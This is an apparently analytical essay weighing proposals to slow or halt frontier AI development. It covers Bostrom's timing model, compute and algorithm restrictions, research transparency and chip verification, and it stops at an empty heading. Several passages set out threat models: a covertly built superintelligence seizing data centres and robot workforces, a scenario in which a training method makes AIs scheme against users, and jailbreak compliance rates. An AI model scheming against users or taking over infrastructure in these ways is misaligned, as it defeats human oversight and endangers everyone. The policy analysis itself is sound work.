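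Plan S, the AI Futures Project's own version of a halt, has far less legal detail. In the short scenario, the United States and China halt frontier development by 2030. People keep using existing models in existing data centres, auditors from each country work inside the other's projects, and research on better algorithms becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress slows at least tenfold but doesn't stop completely. The project considers this simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong, though AI companies would oppose it more strongly. The member who wrote the scenario said in the AI Futures Project thread that it deliberately trails off without a specific outcome.

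### How a halt would end

That open ending is the main objection to a halt. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project's researchers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, so in their view a halt only postpones the question of how to build it safely. They suspect governments would eventually need something like Plan A anyway. Alexander's worries about going too slowly apply here too. As the blogger hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary*, the deal could collapse, perhaps into a worse geopolitical situation than before. A covert project would also have more time.

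A project member describes how this might look in 2040. Negotiations on restarting AI development safely have dragged on for years and seem unlikely ever to succeed. Meanwhile, a covert project has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years away from automating AI research.

MIRI's draft formally provides a way to end the halt. The United States and China could amend the agreement whenever they both agreed, and all the parties would meet every three years to review it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. They also point out that leaders can always end a long halt early, but may run out of time if they have prepared only for a short one.

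This answers the claim that a halt has no exit, but it doesn't show that anyone would reach that exit. Either country could refuse to lift the limits, and a country that expected to fall behind afterwards would have a reason to refuse. The conditions are also somewhat circular. Researchers could build up a record on existing models, but people would still disagree about whether methods that work on those models would work on something much smarter, and the treaty forbids building anything that might settle the disagreement.

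Some supporters of a halt think the missing knowledge is mostly theoretical. One commenter wants to stop the large companies but let researchers such as MIRI's, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes continue. The commenter says their work will need hardly any compute for a few more decades. If so, a halt would slow alignment research very little. Plan A's supporters expect a halt to slow it a lot, because they count on AIs to do most of the work. Another commenter objects that a pause without more capable AIs would bring much less benefit.

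Others would use the time to make people smarter. One commenter, who thinks we may be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, argues for human intelligence enhancement and imagines raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations. The average person would then score about 145, a score that roughly one person in 740 reaches now. The commenter also imagines a drop of the same size. People that much less intelligent would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, so a smarter population might see options that we can't.

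The Plan S scenario gives two objections to making people smarter so that they will be more careful. First, many of the people racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, so it is unclear that more intelligence would make people more careful. Second, a change on that scale would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and is very unlikely even within 60.

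The second reply is weaker if a few hundred exceptional researchers would be enough, but producing even that many would take a long time. Another commenter, kman, who is starting an organisation to work on enhancement, thinks that engineering embryos will quite likely work within a couple of decades and that enhancing adults is a lot harder. The first enhanced children would then be old enough to do research in the 2060s. So enhancement is a reason for a halt only if the halt can last about 40 years, but the AI Futures Project thinks that Plan S would plausibly collapse within ten years.

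A more drastic version of Plan S is meant to make such a collapse less dangerous. One commenter proposes that governments destroy a large share of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the deal then failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and could use that time to revive the deal. The commenter also expects waiting itself to help, and would rather build superintelligence in a world where the great powers get along as well as France and Germany do today. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, but didn't think the extra warning time was clearly worth losing the use of existing AI. The project member thought the idea "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world with few others.

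## The case against seeking a global slowdown

People who want a slowdown and people who want a halt both want governments to delay superintelligence. Many others think governments shouldn't try. Some expect superintelligence to save so many lives that delaying it would let many people die. Others doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, or want democracies to stay ahead of China rather than make a deal with the Chinese government. These views partly conflict, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to hurry towards it.

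### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each day of delay could mean that many avoidable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die in that time, or 8% of everyone alive. Suppose a superintelligence would have saved all of them. Then, counting only deaths, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about eight percentage points or more.

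Bostrom counts years of life instead, which makes the case for haste much stronger. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching immediately and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy if

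(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Much of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended the average from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

Governments can also launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's basic model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and safety work shrinks the remaining risk at a constant rate s. It follows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

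(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by a tenth each year (s ≈ 0.105), this comes to about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, it gets there in eight months. The best waits for some other starting points are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
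| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, most of the best delays are short, either because safety work succeeds quickly or because it achieves too little to justify waiting. But Plan A's ten years is close to the best delay for someone who thinks the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Even in this model, someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should want to wait for decades.

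The results also depend a lot on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. Discounting favours delay here because the benefit of launching is mostly centuries of extra life, while a failed launch would kill people right away.

A more basic problem is that the model overstates how many people die during a short wait. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But the actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lowers the target risk from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the best wait from a starting risk of 20% from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat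 shorter than that, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. Still, the correction turns a case for launching almost immediately into a case for roughly Plan A's delay.

### When to pause, and for whose sake

In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can work with the dangerous system itself. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. The best pause is about 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to human-level AI quickly and then pausing before going further.

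Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Plan A whom thezvi quotes, makes a similar point by asking what anyone could have learned from a 2023 AI pause about making Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe. He thinks safety has improved along with capability, and that companies will keep working on it because customers want AIs that do what they're told. Larsen replied that Plan A saves its long pause for AIs at the level of top experts.

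Plan A and Bostrom both put the main pause late, but Plan A would make the approach to it about five years longer. They also differ about the length of the pause, though perhaps by less than it seems. Under Plan A, AIs as good as top medical researchers would be working during the pause, and if they brought death rates down, fewer people would die during the wait. If death rates plummet at the start of the pause, Bostrom's best wait for a 50% risk rises from 16 months to over six years. He doubts that they would fall so quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

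All of this counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom says so in his subtitle, and he cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against other dangers that build up while humanity waits. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and all other non-AI dangers together have a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation each year. Waiting ten years then adds a risk of about 2%, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about two percentage points. Even so, it describes as surprising how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

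Delay would also reduce economic growth, but this is a weaker argument than the one about lives. Bostrom cites economists who find that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them while extra years of life keep their value. Plan A also forecasts extremely fast economic growth during the slowdown.

A reader of the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its calculation works by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he wouldn't call the paper's perspective the correct moral view, only something that might be part of that view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. Bostrom expects older people to want an earlier launch, other things equal, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

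Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy. He can imagine the United States and China jointly suspending large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors, but he is much more worried about a long prohibition. Governments might impose a ban too early, see nothing happen, and be unwilling to pause again when it mattered. They might exempt the military, which would then do the work in secret. A ban meant to be temporary might also become permanent.

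Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, the proposed slowdown, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He calls this playing Russian roulette with everyone, the comparison that Bostrom rejects, but thinks every alternative is worse. Even if he and Bostrom agreed about the value of curing ageing, they could still disagree about the delay, because they would also need to settle how dangerous a launch in 2030 would be and how much safer ten years of work would make it.

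### If institutions set the pace

Other critics think both sides of that argument misunderstand AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. In their view, it could change nearly everything without behaving like a separate superintelligent species.

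Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this into a programme for a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. The useful question is then how to make drug testing quicker without making it unsafe. Neither people who expect superintelligence to cure everything nor people who want to protect existing institutions pay much attention to that question.

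Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that capability decides everything. This assumption leads the executives to want more capability and the critics to want to slow its growth. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that still work when some people have dangerous AI. They call this kind of resilience the most neglected part of the response. They also grant that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time.

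Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence against a coming intelligence explosion is that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check but lags on open-ended work. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is decent evidence that the agents couldn't yet do AI research on their own. It is weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, and they plan to repeat the test with better models. The result is also compatible with Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research, because an assistant can be very useful without being able to do the whole job.

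Others criticize the premise more bluntly. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream still shapes the debate. Ramez Naam, quoted by thezvi, says steeply diminishing returns make an explosion driven by software alone improbable. He would change his mind if he saw evidence of very fast progress together with a risk of losing control. A reader who deploys AI for a living points to liability, procurement and office politics, and says more capable models have so far needed more people to put them to use.

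This last point is a good reason to doubt Plan A's growth figures, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers before it can use a new AI, but an AI company can mostly decide for itself whether to use its own models for research. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few data centres while other businesses were still negotiating contracts to use AI. To rule this out, you have to think that AI research has bottlenecks that AI can't remove, such as the compute and time that experiments take.

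Resilience would also have to improve quickly. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that people find destructive uses for a new technology more easily than constructive ones, and that society has become bad at coping with the disruption. If this is right, it is a reason to invest in resilience but also not to count on it. Plan A includes some of the same defensive work, so its proponents don't have to choose between a slowdown and resilience. They mainly doubt that better biosecurity and software would protect anyone from a misaligned superintelligence.

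The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, supports independent audits, transparency from developers and measures to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. Each would be a useful step towards a verified slowdown, though he can support them without wanting one.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the argument depends on how capable AI will become and how soon. He would side with Plan A's detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's position if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but he is confident of neither. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally bad pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if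 enough of them occur. Thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already rushed past many things they used to call red lines. The warning signs could also come too late, since an intelligence explosion inside one company might not cause unemployment until it was impossible to stop.

### Keeping the democracies ahead

In its essay *2028* (14 May 2026), Anthropic accepts that transformative AI is close but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Plan A. It wants the United States and its allies to get further ahead of China, because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and military power. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, and AI could do that work instead.

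The plan depends on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have stayed close anyway by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Anthropic thinks the democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed these loopholes. In its good scenario for 2028, China doesn't match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Washington does nothing and Chinese models are at most a few months behind.

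Anthropic also thinks an American lead would make AI safer, because when the race is close, companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

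Anthropic's proposal is hard to combine with Plan A, which would have American companies publish the methods that Anthropic wants to stop China from copying. Anthropic is also one of the companies that would benefit from the proposal, so it makes sense to check how much its argument shows.

The lead may not last. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, and on current trends twice as many could be based in China as in the United States by 2028. Anthropic would answer that researchers can't do much without compute. That seems right for now, but the argument depends on export controls working much better than they have so far.

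Even with a lasting lead over China, several American companies would still be racing each other, so Washington would have to regulate them as well. A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time to work on safety. If alignment takes as long as Kokotajlo expects, that work might need most or all of a 12-month lead. But in Anthropic's good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028. Supporters and opponents of the slowdown therefore disagree partly about China, but mostly about whether a year or two is enough to make superintelligence safe.

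### A deal without a procedure

Some objections apply even if you share Plan A's aims. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the AI Futures Project, approves of the emphasis on open research but objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes. It takes a worrying example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AIs pick up new abilities on the job. Safety tests done before release would then tell regulators much less. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides.

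The critic points out that countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by strength alone. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. Without such a procedure, nobody can know that the governments would make wise decisions, but the scenario assumes they would.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, and added that public research and case-by-case bargaining would still be a big improvement on the present. This seems true, but it mostly addresses whether the deal would be good if countries signed it. The critic also doubts that they would sign, because each government would exchange a vague danger from AI for a definite one, a rival able to cripple its economy.

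The critic also suspected that a confident China wouldn't think it needed a deal. The author conceded that this would undermine much of the argument that China would sign, but noted that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. Neither was confident about whether China would catch up.

The critic's remaining objection, which is about values, is that if nearly everything people do runs through AI, inspectors who can see what the chips are doing could let governments see nearly all of it. The author thinks surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a full shutdown, and offered to drop Plan A's ban on publishing the weights of advanced models and to let far more AI use go unrecorded.

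## What to restrict: chips, algorithms or the spread of research

AI improves when developers get more compute and when they find better ways to use it, so governments that want to slow AI down have to decide which to restrict. Plan A would mostly restrict better methods. Companies would keep building data centres, and most of the improvement would come from larger training runs with fairly familiar designs. Tom Davidson suggests the reverse in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He would ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly on existing hardware. Others would cut the chip supply much further, or dismantle it.

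Governments also have to decide who may learn about new methods. Plan A would publish nearly all of them, which some critics consider the worst possible choice.

### How stored compute would speed up a renewed race

Davidson argues that Plan A would create a compute overhang, which would speed up any intelligence explosion that followed a collapse of the deal.

Suppose that the last step to superintelligence would take 12 months with the compute available when countries sign, and that compute has grown tenfold by the time the deal collapses. If research speed grows in proportion to compute, the step now takes 1.2 months. If speed grows only with the square root of compute, it takes about 3.8 months. The AI Futures Project estimates, in a figure Davidson cites, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so the step would take about 2.4 months.

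Compute would probably grow by much more than ten times. From the growth rates in a Plan A supplement, Davidson works out that it would grow about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The same 12-month step would then take:

| Growth in compute | Speed grows with the square root | Five times faster per tenfold | Speed grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.8 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
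| 100 times (about 2033) | 1.2 months | 15 days | 3.7 days |
| 10,000 times (about 2040) | 3.7 days | 14 hours | 53 minutes |

It's hard to take the bottom row literally. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps need time that no amount of compute can shorten, such as waiting a week to see how an attempt went. If two of the 12 months are waits like this, ten times the compute gets the step down to three months at best, and even 10,000 times the compute can't get it below two. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly warns against applying simple growth models far outside the range anyone has observed. AIs might find ways around many of the waits, but they would have to get around almost all of them to finish in a day. Even going from a year to two or three months would be bad, though, because governments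 would have much less time to notice a problem and respond.

How much the overhang matters also depends on how high the risk already was. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the new data centres might cause one.

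Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. One way to study this is to estimate r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, they would gradually slow down. Existing estimates for language models and other kinds of AI have error ranges wide enough to include values above and below 1.

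Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because Plan A lets companies develop and publish them before governments decide whether anyone may use them. A country that broke the deal could then start using all the forbidden ones almost at once. By then, many more companies and countries would also have the compute and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion.

### Letting algorithms advance instead

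If governments had banned new data centres, countries that went back to racing would first have to build them, which takes a long time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he considers Davidson's plan a very reasonable alternative and would be happy with it. He prefers to let compute grow mainly because governments can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget how to build a more capable kind of AI.

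He also suspects that most of the danger comes from changes in the kind of AI people build. A bigger model of a familiar design is only slightly riskier than a smaller one, but a new paradigm could break the alignment and control techniques that researchers developed for the old one.

Spare compute would also let companies use the safer but less efficient designs that Kokotajlo expects them to need. Davidson takes from Plan A a growth rate in compute of about fivefold a year for the early 2030s. At that rate, if an alignment technique took ten times the compute, companies could make up for it in about 17 months. Later in the decade, when growth slows, it would take between three and ten years. Under Davidson's plan, companies would have no new chips, so they would have to take the compute from their other work.

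Davidson agrees that it is probably safer to make AI more capable by adding compute, and calls this "a big deal". He also concedes that algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, though better security would help. Companies could favour algorithms that only work at a very large scale, or fit their software so closely to their own chips that it would run badly on anyone else's. He thinks people will eventually have to learn to align the less readable designs, so Plan A partly postpones the problem until more capable AIs can help with it.

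His main argument for starting with algorithms is that it keeps more options open. If governments couldn't be confident in the new designs, they could allow more data centres and get further progress from compute, although this would take a while. If they started with compute and then found they couldn't reliably detect cheating, they would have to destroy a lot of very valuable data centres and chip factories, which people would be very reluctant to do.

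This is a good argument about compute, but it leaves out Kokotajlo's point about algorithms. Suppose three years of software progress turned up a dangerous method. Governments could then switch to building data centres, but everyone would still know the method, and each new data centre would give anyone cheating more compute to run it on. So the switch is easy only if it comes before the discovery. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, though he leans towards starting with algorithms. If countries would really destroy the new data centres after a breakdown, Plan A's overhang mostly goes away and its safety advantages remain.

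### Cutting the chip supply

Alternatively, governments could heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithmic research continue, relying on the chip shortage to slow algorithmic progress as well. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thread calls this "Plan A*" and thinks that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

Restricting chips may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to find out which algorithms work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even ordinary delays in building data centres may leave companies with less compute for the experiments that lead to new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of slower compute growth on AI capabilities. From 2019 to 2025, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the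 time doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. The model assumes that experiments drive algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too.

If this is right, governments could slow both kinds of progress without judging any research. But the model, as its creators acknowledge, rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is what Plan A is designed to prevent. If AIs could find much better algorithms with the chips companies already have, a ban on new chips would come too late.

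Kokotajlo points out more generally that people who think compute is the bottleneck should also think AI is relatively easy to govern. He adds that if they think a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could produce superintelligence, they should be even more alarmed by the giant data centres that companies run today with hardly any restrictions.

A halt can create an overhang as well. If governments stopped frontier training but let chip factories expand and chip designs improve for decades, a race after the halt could be much faster than one today. A commenter in the same thread thinks this could make Plan S worse than no deal, and would rather have governments shrink the stock of chips and ban research into more efficient ones. MIRI's draft would do some of this by restricting chip research and possibly capping chip production.

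The most drastic proposal is to destroy much of the world's stock of AI chips and the means of making more. Its proponent would destroy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and break up the engineering teams so that people gradually forgot how to rebuild.

China's attempt to build these machines gives some support to the proponent's guess that recovery would take 10 to 20 years. Another commenter, citing press reports, says the attempt began in roughly 2019. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, finished a prototype in China in 2025, but it had not yet made working chips, and the government was aiming for it to do so in 2028. Meeting that target would take about nine years in total, even with experienced staff and a lot of state money. Rebuilding might go faster if governments had kept capable AIs running on some of the remaining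 chips, since the AIs could help with the engineering.

One commenter suggests a slower version that would end production of lithography machines, shut down existing ones, and let the stock of chips shrink as they wear out or governments buy them back. The commenter expects this to return chip technology to about its 2005 level. It would affect every kind of computer, and the commenter concedes that it would be much harder politically than a ban on AI training alone.

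The proponent has three replies to the worry that hidden chips would matter more in a world with few others: most of the hidden chips would probably fail after about five years, spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding a secret project, and even a successful project would have little to work with. Under Plan A, a secretly built superintelligence could try to take over huge data centres and a large robot workforce. In a world without them, it would have to build its own factories, and people would probably notice. The last reply seems the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to find the project early, but it assumes that a superintelligence couldn't do much without a lot of visible industry.

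### Publishing the research

Plan A is unusual in trying to slow the development of algorithms while making them public. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, research data centres would keep their code, prompts and AI reasoning in an archive. Anyone could request material from it, or pay to run experiments on the latest models. The weights, many of the datasets and some other details would stay secret.

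To protect the weights, each site would send out only about one megabyte of data per second and post everything it sent on a public website. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to copy, so the limit alone would protect a model of that size for far less than the decades Kokotajlo describes. Posting the data publicly would help, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as something harmless.

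The supplement also considers more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded site, and the public would see only redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", they would have to stay on site and could tell the outside world almost nothing. The AI Futures Project's rough guesses are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security.

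The project's members say they aren't security experts, but the pattern makes sense. Researchers who go home at night can remember a good idea, so filtering would prevent less than a third of the leaks. To prevent most of them, governments would have to confine the researchers, and everyone else would have to trust the few auditors confined with them. The project accepts the leaks because it considers poor regulation a bigger danger than covert projects.

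Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes evaluating companies without this openness. Its author works at METR, which questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of their AIs. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of them. When METR could finally talk to more outside experts, many new considerations came up. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

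This is one evaluator's account of one exercise, but the companies had agreed to take part. Inspectors would probably learn even less from an unwilling company. The author still doesn't expect full transparency, because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and thinks a more limited system of third-party audits is more likely.

The AI Futures Project also argues that transparency would make companies less eager to invent new methods. A company has little reason to replace readable reasoning with neuralese if its competitors will see the result immediately. Under private audits, it could keep the advantage to itself, so it would have a reason to persuade the government that neuralese was safe.

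Commenters raised several objections to this argument. A company can still profit from being first. Researchers like to publish, and companies that let them may find it easier to hire them. Google's researchers published the transformer design, and other companies built their products on it. One commenter reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, accepted much of this on a podcast and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Transparency would also weaken the commercial incentive for safety research, since competitors could copy that too, and companies might avoid tests whose results could embarrass them.

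### An algorithm that runs on modest hardware

A more serious objection is that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that people could build superhuman AI without a large data centre. Inspecting large data centres would then no longer help. A commenter in the AI Futures Project thread raises this objection and thinks researchers will probably find such an algorithm if they can keep communicating freely. People could also use published techniques to improve models whose weights are already public.

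One commenter on thezvi's post replies that sudden design breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. Another estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both points make such a breakthrough less likely in any given year. But that record comes from human researchers, and under Plan A huge numbers of expert-level AIs would eventually work on AI research, so breakthroughs may come more often than they have in the past.

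The commenter would instead restrict who can learn about new methods. Only researchers with a security clearance would have access to advanced AI knowledge, and sharing it with anyone else would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither country thought the other was using secrecy to get ahead. The United States has for decades restricted what experts can publish about radar and nuclear weapons, which the commenter takes as evidence that such rules can last. These restrictions would slow research drastically, which the commenter considers most of the benefit.

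A member of the Plan A team replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge how risky AI was and whether companies' safety arguments were sound. Restricting speech also has its usual drawbacks. The member was open to the idea if there was enough political will and someone found a way to limit the harm.

This drawback matters more if companies keep training new models, because outsiders then need to see the research to catch mistakes. The commenter would prefer to ban new models altogether, which would leave outsiders much less to check.

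Secrecy also wouldn't solve the problem if someone did find the algorithm. Another participant pointed out that both governments would know about it and could each run it in secret. The original commenter agreed that this would be very bad news, and still put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95%. The restrictions would only buy time before the discovery.

Another argument for secrecy is that governments can publish research later but can't take it back once it is public. That is a reason to start with filtered transparency and open up gradually. But outsiders would then see the least in the first years, when regulators would have the least experience and most need outside help.

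### Deciding which advances to allow

Governments that let research continue have to decide which new methods companies may use, whatever research they publish. Many of these decisions would be hard even for honest experts. The transparency supplement gives the example of a design that would make AI more capable, because it learns from less data, but is also easier to interpret, so banning it would give up a safety improvement. Alignment research has the same problem, because researchers probably can't solve alignment without also discovering ways to make AI more capable.

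Companies might also mislead the regulators. Kokotajlo describes a case in which a company presents an experiment as harmless alignment research when it is really training an AI towards superintelligence. A few government auditors might not notice the deception. If the logs were public, rival companies would also read them, and they have the expertise to spot it and a reason to complain.

Davidson's plan would probably need better regulators than Plan A, because nearly all progress would come from new methods. Regulators couldn't just reject every unfamiliar design and wait for more compute.

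The commenter who invented the story about an Indian company's training method doubts that more information would be enough. Later in the story, researchers find signs that the new method makes AIs more inclined to scheme against their users, but other companies have already been scaling it up for weeks. The American agency needs another month to reach the president, who then has to persuade several other leaders to give up a popular product because of a score that few of them understand.

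Suppose regulators halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the most this commenter expects of them, and that methods would otherwise triple in efficiency each year. Ten years would then bring five years' worth of progress, which cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 243. A training run that takes 100,000 chips at the start would take about 400 at the end. The real number would probably be higher, since many improvements only work at a large scale. But if it were even close to 400, inspectors would have to be able to find clusters of a few hundred chips.

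## Whether compliance could be verified

Finding nearly all of the world's AI chips looks much more achievable than finding every cluster of a few hundred, which nobody can promise. The chips are expensive, only a few factories make them, and their owners mostly keep them in enormous data centres. To verify either a slowdown or a halt, inspectors would have to control the supply of new chips, account for existing ones, get both into declared data centres, and then confirm what the chips are being used for. The last step is by far the hardest, because a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

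### Following the chips

Tracking new chips is the easy part of verification. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Under Plan A, the United States and China would order TSMC and the few other factories that matter to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the shipments.

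The US government already requires some of this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists rules from January 2026 that make chip makers check who their customers are and have an outside laboratory confirm how powerful the chips are. Scott Alexander compares Plan A's further rules to those for medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and record each sale. He guesses that the regulatory burden on chip companies would rise from about average for American industries to around the 95th percentile. That would annoy the companies, but most other people would hardly notice.

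Existing chips take more work to account for. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are easy to find. Inspectors would look for the rest in the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, though these records are less reliable for smuggled chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips this way. They would then move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side could inspect.

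Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours an estimate that 99% of the compute useful for AI sits in large data centres rather than in laptops and small companies' servers. If he is right, inspectors can ignore those smaller machines. But the 99% is not comparable with the 98.5%, because a large data centre that a government never declared would count towards the 99% and could still be missing from the 98.5%.

Laptops and phones matter little for now because they work badly together. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. This could change if people buy much more hardware. At current growth rates, the world's output of consumer computing would double by the mid-2030s, and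 Plan A would then tax ordinary chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that companies will be able to spread training over many sites with hardly any loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They chose pessimistic assumptions, rather than forecasting what was likely, so that their proposals would still work if things turned out badly. If training did spread this way, MIRI's proposed 16-chip threshold would be more suitable than a system that covers only giant sites.

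### Checking computations without seeing them

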